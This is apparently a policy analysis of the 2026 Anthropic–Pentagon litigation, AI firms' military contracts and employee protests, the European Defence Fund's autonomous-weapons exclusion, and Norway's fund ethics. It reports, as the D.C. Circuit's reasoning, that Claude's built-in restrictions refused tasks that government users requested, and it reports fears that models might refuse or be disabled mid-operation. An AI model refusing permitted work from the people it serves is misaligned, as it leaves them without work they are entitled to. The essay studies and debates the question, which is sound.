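Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove this under the First Amendment, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can then try to prove it would have done the same anyway. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memo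 cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The department had accepted both exclusions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's public statement.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered no penalty until it refused a contract term. In response, Lin cited the government's own filings, in which its lawyers feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. She concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. This conclusion is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because Hegseth's ultimatum had offered to spare Anthropic the designation if it signed. But Anthropic's refusal to sign does not explain why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from customers that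 had nothing to do with the military.

Lin also found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk as defined in § 3252. Congress passed that section in 2010 out of concern about attacks on defence networks through a globalised computer industry. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems over the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. Lin read this as covering hidden acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities as Anthropic sues Trump* reports that in March she had called the government's reading an "Orwellian notion".

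The department had also broken its own procedures. Its rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Lin found no sign that he had. Hegseth also gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. A hearing would have been useful because Michael's memo warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government stopped defending the claim.

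Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin struck down that order and stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. Her ruling still allows the department to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's deference to the secretary

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. In a brief quoted by Law & Crime, the government argued that courts owe a secretary the most deference when he predicts threats to national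 security. Anthropic countered in its brief, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026), that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems".

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. In an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, it found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, MeriTalk reports. Restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was able and prepared to train Claude to obey the contract's limits, so the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Reuters' *US appeals court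 upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. The due process claim failed because the department promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, and let it contest them.

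Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Her reading of § 4713 is close to Lin's reading of § 3252.

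### Where the rulings conflict

The rulings are legally compatible because the statutes differ. Under § 3252 the threat must come from an "adversary", while § 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", so a secretary using § 4713 has less to prove about the supplier's loyalty. The measures under review also differed in breadth. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an attack on Anthropic's private business, which are hard to explain as the result of a failed contract negotiation. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own procurement, which is much easier to explain that way.

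The disagreement about the technology is harder to reconcile. Lin relied on unrebutted testimony that the department tests each model extensively before deployment and that Anthropic cannot alter it afterwards. She treated the CDC's trouble as a problem with a commercial version that the company had worked promptly to fix. The D.C. Circuit treated past refusals as evidence of what Anthropic could do again. Its concern is reasonable, because training shapes every version of Claude and no test can cover every situation in a war. But any large AI model may behave unexpectedly, even if its maker accepts "any lawful use". The government conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted the company.

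The government's argument about opacity also supports Anthropic's refusal. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them like hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). If the department cannot rule out that Claude will unexpectedly refuse to attack, it cannot rule out an unexpected attack on the wrong target either. Amodei had made much the same point when he told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

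A contractual limit is hard to enforce in a classified network, so a supplier that wants its limit to hold has reason to train its model to refuse. But the D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's willingness and ability to do that as part of the risk. Under that reasoning, other suppliers that make their limits more enforceable would also strengthen the department's case for excluding them.

### Who should set the terms

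Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's chief executive. If every supplier set its own conditions, officers would have to check each one's usage policy before an operation. A company might also set a bad rule. A ban on all fully autonomous weapons, for example, could stop a ship from using Claude to defend against missiles that arrive too fast for its crew to respond.

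Michael's strongest example came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. He testified that Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its exclusions. A commander under fire could not work that way. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei assured the department before the designation that he did not object to it.

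Anthropic argued that it was declining to sell a product for a job the product could not do safely. Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He presented the exclusions as based on the developer's knowledge of how its models fail, much as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine for aircraft. Pointing to existing law does not fully rebut his argument, because the rules on autonomous weapons are vague and the department interprets them for itself. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the exclusions would have restricted the department little in 2026, but unlike a statement of intent, they would also have bound the next secretary.

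Each side is persuasive about its own decisions. A government should not have to run a war under a supplier's terms, and a company should not have to supply a use that it considers unsafe or wrong. The department could have satisfied both by ending the contract and buying from someone else. Anthropic's position is harder to defend where it wanted to keep selling Claude on its own conditions, but the department could refuse that offer like any other. The government is harder to defend for going beyond refusal and labeling the company a national security threat. A company that turns down a customer's terms can normally expect to lose the customer, but this label does it far more harm, and other suppliers will notice.

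### What the courts can limit

After the two rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and Pentagon contractors' use of Claude outside defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing, with no decision on that request. Anthropic could also turn to the Supreme Court. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's final ruling. The government had already appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

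Refusing was potentially very costly for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients linked to the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the measures. However, Claude overtook OpenAI's ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

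The government also still wanted Anthropic's help. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. A company with many other customers and a model the government wants can survive such a dispute. A start-up that depends on one Pentagon contract probably could not, so it is more likely to accept "any lawful use" without a public argument.

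Courts have limited power over autonomous weapons because American judges seldom review military force directly. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear claims over a US missile strike on a Sudanese medicine factory because it considered the decision to attack a political question. The two courts in Anthropic's cases could decide only what the government may do to a supplier that refuses, since Anthropic did not ask them to stop a weapon or to decide how much human control the law requires. Even if Anthropic won on every claim, the department could buy from a company that does not impose Anthropic's limits.

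If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, Hegseth can back his January memo with the threat of exclusion. Congress could remove that threat by restricting both statutes to covert sabotage. It could also set legal limits on autonomous weapons, as some bills senators introduced during the dispute would do. Those limits would bind the department whichever company it bought from, so no supplier would lose business for insisting on them.

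## Other AI companies and their employees

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors accepted them despite objections from many of their employees. Employees had won a similar dispute in 2018, when they pressured Google into leaving Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. That victory stopped less military work than they had hoped, and its main written result, Google's pledge not to develop AI for weapons, lasted less than seven years.

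### The Maven protest and Google's pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, partly to help find targets. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

Google also published AI principles in 2018, promising to keep its AI out of weapons meant mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left over the company's Pentagon work, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that the principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, signed a separate pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders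 also signed, as did Jeff Dean, a prominent Google engineer who later became the company's chief scientist.

The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long history of intelligence work, became the main contractor, and Maven grew into the targeting software that US forces use today.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Google had made the promise to the public and its staff, but neither could legally enforce it.

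### What the 2026 contracts allow

By 1 May 2026 eight companies had agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes Elon Musk's xAI) and the start-up Reflection. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use".

**OpenAI** signed its contract with the Department of War on 27 February and published part of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons among the company's "red lines". The contract is much weaker because its ban on the department letting the system direct such weapons on its own applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

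This clause would probably not stop a commander from using OpenAI's model to direct an approved drone swarm that selects its own targets, because neither US law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to approve each strike. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) likewise concludes that the clause adds no significant constraint to "all lawful purposes".

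OpenAI also says the contract holds the department to the policies of early 2026 even if the department later loosens them. That matters because Trump has since ordered a new directive. Howard and Versweyveld find nothing in the published text that would have this effect. They cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court decided that a contractual duty to follow "all applicable statutes" covered later laws. The comparison is imperfect because that case concerned Congress's freedom to pass new laws, whereas the Pentagon is free to promise a supplier that it will do less than the law allows. But the Pentagon would have to say so explicitly, and the published clause mentions the directive's date only in a sentence about testing.

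OpenAI's technical safeguards may limit the department more than the clause does. The department can use its models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs the filters that block certain requests, and its security-cleared engineers work alongside officials. Anthropic had no comparable view of how the department used Claude. A model kept in the cloud cannot run on a drone, but it could still choose targets and send them to drones by radio. The restriction also makes little difference to the Pentagon for now. A DeepMind researcher said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone.

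It is unclear how much OpenAI's filters will block. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that documents the Pentagon released after a lawsuit describe models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The later contract for classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text.

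**Google** accepted looser terms in April. The news site The Information, citing a source, reported that Google's contract says the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told the site that this wording is not legally binding, so the Pentagon could ignore it without breaching the contract, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The contract also denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own.

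**xAI, Microsoft and Amazon** agreed to similar "any lawful purpose" terms, Nolan reports. Without the full contracts, outsiders can't tell whether any of the three negotiated an exception for autonomous weapons. The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI first signed in 2025. Only one of the contracts, OpenAI's, covers a classified network. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

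### Letters, a court brief and resignations

Google employees began to organise before the company had signed any deal. In late February, about 250 employees from DeepMind and Google's research division signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits. More than 900 Google employees publicly called on the company to support Anthropic's two exclusions. In March, researchers from Google and OpenAI, including Dean, signed a brief backing Anthropic in court. Microsoft filed its own brief, but Google did not.

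The researchers' brief may have delayed Google's deal. Turner quotes a New York Times report that the brief reminded officials of 2018 and made some worry that Google would back out again. If the brief did delay the deal, it gained the protesters a few weeks. It also gave Google's management a commercial reason to stand firm, since a supplier known for quitting loses business.

In a letter on 27 April, more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026). They argued that Google could not know how the Pentagon used its AI on secret networks, or stop harmful uses there. Google signed the contract the same day. The letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names, a quarter of the 2018 total.

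Several people then left. Turner resigned, and so did a Google director in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electrical grids, quit in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work (Dennis, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*). Dean left in August, but Turner says no public information connects that departure to the Pentagon. None of these resignations is known to have changed the contract.

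Protesters at OpenAI had slightly more success. The February deal led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal, and on 2 March the company announced a new clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, but no change to the clause on autonomous weapons. Because customers were also boycotting the company, it is hard to say how much of the change was due to employees.

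Google stopped bidding for one drone contract, which Turner attributes to an ethics review. Such a review can catch a project that is obviously a weapon, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose model, because the company approves the sale before the customer has decided how to use the model.

### Why employees had less power than in 2018

An AI company depends on a few people with rare skills, and Turner built his campaign around this dependence. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that ten of the people hardest to replace, or Dean alone, could change Pichai's mind. Several senior colleagues signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. If Turner is right, we can't tell from this episode whether such a threat would have worked.

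Senior staff also have reasons to stay. They hold shares, like their colleagues, and may believe they can do more good from inside. Hassabis made the last argument to his staff, saying that what matters is a seat at the table. Turner replies that Hassabis had that seat throughout the negotiations and the deal still contained no binding limit. Hassabis may have prevented a worse deal, though the reported terms leave little room for one.

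Publicity gives ordinary employees some influence, because an AI company needs to recruit people who want to feel good about their work. But bad publicity hurts less when every competitor has signed the same terms. Google could also point to Anthropic's punishment as the consequence of refusing.

Organising has become harder as well. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs have weakened staff across the industry. In 2024 Google fired employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS). Secrecy added to the problem in 2026, when Google did not announce the Pentagon deal internally and some staff did not know about the letter against it.

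This pressure does not reach companies whose employees chose defence work. An engineer who joins a drone manufacturer has usually already decided that the work is morally acceptable. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, told Dennis that he admires the Google protesters but that their salaries let them "afford to have whatever position they want". He thinks it would be irresponsible to hold back while adversaries advance. His point about salaries also explains why protest is concentrated at the big AI labs, where people can quit and find another well-paid job.

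Liguori now thinks petitions were not enough and that DeepMind's staff should have gone on strike. Some of them have been trying to form a union in London. British law protects a strike only if it is mainly about the workers' own employment, such as their pay or duties, so a strike to cancel a Pentagon contract might be unlawful. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would more likely be protected. That right would spare individuals from work they object to, but Google could give the work to someone else.

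### One refusal or a shared term

If one AI company refuses, the Pentagon can use another, and it has arranged its purchases to make switching easy. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) notes that the department presented its eight agreements as a way to avoid depending on any one vendor. If Google had refused in April, the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI and xAI.

A term that every capable supplier insisted on would be harder for the Pentagon to get around. It would have to accept the term, do without the best models, build its own or force a company to comply. In 2026 the Pentagon instead imposed a shared term on its suppliers. Hegseth's January memo gave all AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab, but its weapons clause would limit very little even if every lab adopted it.

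Suppliers could start from a stronger text, Turner's 25-page framework, which rules out autonomous targeting without human control. It allows missile defence, so it addresses the complaint that a company's ban could leave a ship defenceless. A review body inside the company would advise on contracts but could not delay one by more than ten days. If management overrode the body, the company's AI staff would be informed in a yearly report. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised the framework. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner a verdict. Turner has since published a version that any AI provider could use.

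**Competition law** makes it harder for companies to agree on such a text. US companies may not make agreements with competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had broken the law by jointly refusing new cases until the city raised their fees. A court might be more lenient about a joint term on autonomous weapons, because it would not raise anyone's prices. But a company that already has antitrust trouble with the government, as Google does, would be reckless to risk a test case.

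Companies have safer ways to reach the same result. They may lobby Congress together for a law, and each may independently decide to copy a competitor's published clause, but they cannot copy clauses in secret contracts. Employees of different companies can also sign the same letter or brief, as they did in March, with far less legal risk than their employers would face.

**New entrants** weaken a shared term because a supplier that drops it could win the others' business. If each of the eight suppliers independently had a 90% chance of keeping the term, the chance that all eight kept it would be 43%. With four capable suppliers it would be 66%, so the term is more realistic while few companies can build the best models. The Pentagon is willing to buy from newcomers such as Reflection, which DW describes as a start-up making open-source AI.

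Open-weight models are a bigger problem. Their makers publish the trained parameters, so the Pentagon can download a model and run it on its own computers without the maker's help. A licence can forbid military use, but the maker would have no way to detect a breach on a classified network. A shared term would therefore matter only for tasks on which the restricted models are clearly better than the open-weight ones. That might include planning an operation with hundreds of drones, but not picking out a truck in a drone's video, which cheap drone software already does.

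**Government compulsion** threatens a group of companies less than it threatens one company. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic because he had alternatives, but excluding every leading supplier would cut his own department off from their models. He could still turn to the Defense Production Act, as he threatened to do with Anthropic. No court has decided whether that law lets the government make a company retrain a model or remove its safeguards. A company's engineers could also make compulsion slow and unpleasant by resigning, which an order to the company would not prevent.

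A narrower term might avoid that fight. Suppliers could agree to let the Pentagon use a model to select targets only after independent testers had measured its error rate on that task. Officials would find this harder to reject than a ban, because Directive 3000.09 already calls for realistic testing and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said the company's general-purpose models are not trained or evaluated for such uses. Suppliers could raise the term in the working group that, according to OpenAI, the department planned with the AI labs and cloud providers. But they should not set the pass mark themselves. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders already have a growing say in how the government tests and oversees products they profit from.

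## The European Defence Fund and institutional investors

Those who fund a weapon can set conditions before it is built. Since 2021 the European Union has done this through the European Defence Fund, which subsidises joint military research and development but does not finance one kind of autonomous weapon. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds can also refuse to invest in companies whose weapons they consider unacceptable. Norway's government considered doing this for autonomous weapons in 2021 but decided against it, and in 2025 the country suspended all new ethical exclusions.

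### Which weapons the Fund excludes

The Fund has €9.453 billion for 2021 to 2027, a third of it for research and the rest for development. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) bars the Fund from supporting weapons that international law already prohibits. It also bars support for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and attack. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. She infers from the second exclusion that lawmakers thought existing law was insufficient.

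That exclusion, however, applies only to weapons "carrying out strikes against humans", and the regulation does not specify whether a strike on a truck counts as a strike on its driver. If it did, the phrase would hardly narrow the rule, so it probably refers to weapons that search for people. On that reading, the Fund could pay for a drone that picks out supply trucks by itself.

The word "possibility" narrows the rule further, because a weapon seems to qualify for funding if a person could control it, even if nobody has to. The chair of the UN expert group would count a drone as autonomous if its software can also run without the approval button, but under the Fund's rule the same button is an argument for funding the drone. The Commission could answer that a button is not "meaningful" control if the operator has no time to check the target, but the regulation does not define "meaningful"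 either.

Early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes" are also exempt. Missile interceptors would not need this exemption, because they don't target people. It therefore matters mainly for defensive weapons that might hit people, such as an automatic gun guarding a base. Armies can interpret "defensive" very broadly.

### How the rule entered the regulation

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Fund in 2018, it mentioned lethal strikes without human control only in a recital, an introductory passage that explains a law but creates no duty. In September 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on weapons that carry out strikes without meaningful human control, and it then added an exclusion to the Fund's binding text. Parliament's first version of the exclusion covered any lethal autonomous weapon that selects and attacks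 individual targets without such control. The limitation to strikes against humans, the word "possibility" and the defensive exception came later in the negotiations.

All 27 governments voted for the result, though Turek points out that some had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks. The final recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, cites the international obligations of the EU and its members as the reason for the ban on funding illegal weapons, but gives no separate reason for the rule on autonomous weapons.

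The governments' reasons for accepting the rule can only be inferred. They needed Parliament's approval to create the Fund, and the qualifications protected most of the weapons they were likely to want. The rule also did not restrict their own budgets. A government could accept it and still reject a treaty in Geneva without much inconsistency, because only the treaty would restrict its own army.

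### How the Commission screens a project

Each consortium of applicants, normally at least three companies or institutes from three countries, first assesses itself by filling in an ethics questionnaire. It must state which functions of the weapon will be automated or autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. If the software supports human decisions, the consortium must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts of those decisions.

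The Commission and independent experts then screen the answers and look more closely at proposals that raise serious ethical issues. The Commission must reject a proposal that is ethically unacceptable. If it accepts a sensitive one, the funding agreement has to specify the conditions for the work. At this step, a reviewer could require, for example, that a munition break off its attack when it loses contact with its operator.

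ENAAT (2025), a network of European groups that oppose the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and notes that the Commission excluded no companies from the Fund's 2021 call. Those exclusions fall under the EU's general financial rules, which cover reasons such as fraud, so the lack of them doesn't show whether anyone proposed a forbidden weapon. The Commission does not appear to have announced any refusal or redesign under the rule on autonomous weapons. But companies read the rule before they apply and can leave out a function that might break it, at least on paper.

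The regulation requires the Commission to make its ethics procedures as transparent as possible and to cover them in an evaluation report. The Commission could publish how many proposals raised the question of human control and what conditions it imposed, without naming the weapons. Turek suggests inviting the Fund's officials to international talks to explain how they apply the test. They may be the only civil servants in Europe who have to judge whether human control over a proposed weapon is meaningful when deciding whether to fund it.

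### What the rule leaves out

The Fund's exclusions do not apply to national defence spending, which is by far the largest omission. EU governments together spend more than €300 billion a year on defence, while the Fund averages about €1.35 billion. Any of these governments can develop an excluded weapon with its own money.

Even within a joint project, the Fund may be a minor contributor. It normally pays at most 20% of the cost of a prototype, though bonuses, such as one for involving small companies, can raise this to 55%. If a prototype costs €50 million, a refusal would leave the consortium €10 million to €27.5 million short. The consortium must show before it applies that at least two countries intend to buy the product or use the technology, and those governments could fill the gap. The Fund can pay 80% or more of the cost of testing, so a refusal there would hurt more.

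A government can also have the forbidden function added later. The EU does not own the products that companies develop with the Fund's money. A consortium could build a munition that requires approval, and a defence ministry could later pay one of the companies for an update that removes that requirement. In its guidelines, the Commission asks applicants to consider risks through deployment, but the eligibility rule covers only the development work that the Fund supports. The regulation also leaves arms exports to national governments.

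The EU has since created several other defence programmes, which Heuking's *New EDIP Regulation 2025/2643* (2026) lists. EDIRPA supports joint purchases, ASAP expands ammunition production, and EDIP subsidises joint investment and procurement with €1.5 billion. SAFE, which lends governments up to €150 billion to buy equipment, is much bigger than the Fund. The Fund's exclusion does not automatically apply to these programmes, so lawmakers have to write one into each. A weapon developed without the Fund's money can still receive European money when an army buys it.

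The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, doesn't fill these gaps because it exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same recognition software for a weapon and for a factory, the Act applies only to the factory sale.

The Fund's rule may still gain some influence in Ukraine. In December 2025 the EU opened the Fund to Ukrainian participants, who must accept the exclusion to receive funding. Most would lose little, because terminal guidance would remain eligible.

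### How exclusion lists worked for cluster munitions

Private and public investors have much more money than the Fund but a weaker connection to any particular weapon. When a pension fund sells its shares in an arms manufacturer, another investor buys them and the manufacturer loses no cash. Excluding a company from a portfolio works indirectly, by making it somewhat more expensive for the company to issue new shares or bonds and by damaging its reputation.

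Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, are the usual model for restricting investment in a weapon. The 2008 treaty banning these weapons forbids member states to assist anyone in making them. The Norwegian Red Cross argues in *Presiseringer og svar etter møte med Gjedrem-utvalget 7. august* (2026) that the rule against assistance leaves little doubt that investing in the manufacturers breaches Norway's obligations.

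Norway's sovereign wealth fund turned that principle into a list of companies. An independent Council on Ethics investigated the manufacturers and recommended which to exclude, and Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, published the names. Other investors then copied the exclusions, according to the Dutch peace organisation PAX, so a small pension fund could exclude the same companies without paying for its own weapons experts.

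It is less clear how much this changed production. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, but it blamed the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales, so governments probably did more than shareholders to close that market.

A similar list for autonomous weapons would be harder to compile. Investors can recognise a cluster bomb from a sales catalogue, but whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack may depend on a software setting that its manufacturer can change after the investor has checked. The supply chain is also wider, since the same company may sell AI to an army and to millions of ordinary customers.

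### Norway's decision not to exclude autonomous weapons

Campaigners tried anyway, starting with Norway's Oil Fund because many investors followed it. In its *Input to the Review Committee* (2019), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked a government-appointed panel to add fully autonomous weapons to the fund's exclusions. The panel agreed in June 2020. Its proposal, reproduced in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*, would have put "lethal autonomous weapons" on the list with cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

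The government declined in April 2021. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021) accepted that such weapons were fundamentally problematic, but said that they had no clear definition and that, according to the panel, nobody had used them yet. The first reason was fair at the time but is weaker now that the UN experts have agreed on wording for a definition. The second is a poor reason to wait, because investors, like the states that banned blinding lasers, give up least if they act before any large company depends on selling the weapon.

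The question arose again in 2026, when a new committee reviewed the fund's ethics. The Red Cross asked the committee to exclude manufacturers of autonomous weapons that are developed to operate without meaningful human control or that target people. It also wanted the exclusion to cover suppliers of the software that identifies and selects targets or makes the final decision to use force. The Red Cross could cite Norway's own position on weapons without meaningful human control, since Norway had told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law already prohibits them. Norway has not called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

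The Church of Norway also raised the issue, citing Lavender, software Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. Lavender proposed people as targets, but officers decided whether to attack, even if they may have given their approval hastily. It was therefore a decision-support system, and an exclusion of autonomous weapons would probably not cover it unless the committee adopted a much broader criterion.

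### Rearmament and the fund's new rules

By then the fund had stopped excluding companies on ethical grounds. Parliament asked for a review on 4 November 2025, and the government replaced the old guidelines three days later. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) still list weapons that violate humanitarian principles. The examples don't include autonomous weapons, but the list is open-ended, and the Council on Ethics could argue that some belong on it. The council now only passes a company's name to Norges Bank, which may raise the matter with the company as a shareholder.

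The main reason for the change was that the old rules risked forcing the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings, as the investment magazine IPE reported. Dagens PS's *Förslaget* adds that Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg wanted to keep the fund from having to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, over their work for Israel. The US government had already criticised the fund for selling its shares in the American machinery maker Caterpillar.

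This is a serious obstacle to any exclusion that covers military AI. All three companies also supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. Fouche reports in *Le fonds souverain norvégien devrait investir dans les géants de la défense* that ten companies, mostly American technology giants, make up more than 20% of the fund's share portfolio. The fund pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending, so a finance minister has good reason to fear a rule that could force the fund to sell several of these companies at once. The Red Cross's proposal would not automatically do that, since it covers only software that performs the critical functions of a weapon, but the council would have to find out what the Pentagon does with a model on a secret network, which Google's own employees could not do.

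Rearmament weakened the old exclusions further. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* traced the rethink to the war in Ukraine and Donald Trump's wavering on Europe's defence. On 15 October 2026 the committee recommended letting Norway's wealth fund invest in some nuclear weapons producers in allied countries. Fourteen defence companies, together worth about $1 trillion, could become eligible, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems. The committee also wants the fund to be allowed to own companies whose weapons Norway needs for its defence, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*. The committee would drop the criterion on whether a company's customers use its weapons lawfully.

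Stoltenberg sees a contradiction in Norway paying such companies large sums for weapons while considering it unethical to earn much smaller sums from their shares. The Red Cross replies that a state buys weapons to defend itself and shares to make money, so buying the weapons can be justified even when owning the shares is not. That distinction is sound, but it is hard to defend politically when voters see the same missiles protecting them. Refusing to invest in a weapon's maker would be easier to defend if Norway did not buy the weapon and considered it illegal.

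NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that under the committee's plan, Norges Bank could still exclude a company but would normally try to influence it first. For autonomous weapons, influence could work better than selling the shares. A shareholder could, for example, ask a manufacturer to build the approval step into hardware, which the company could do without giving up the product. But the fund typically owns only a percent or two of a company, and the manufacturer's main customer may want the opposite.

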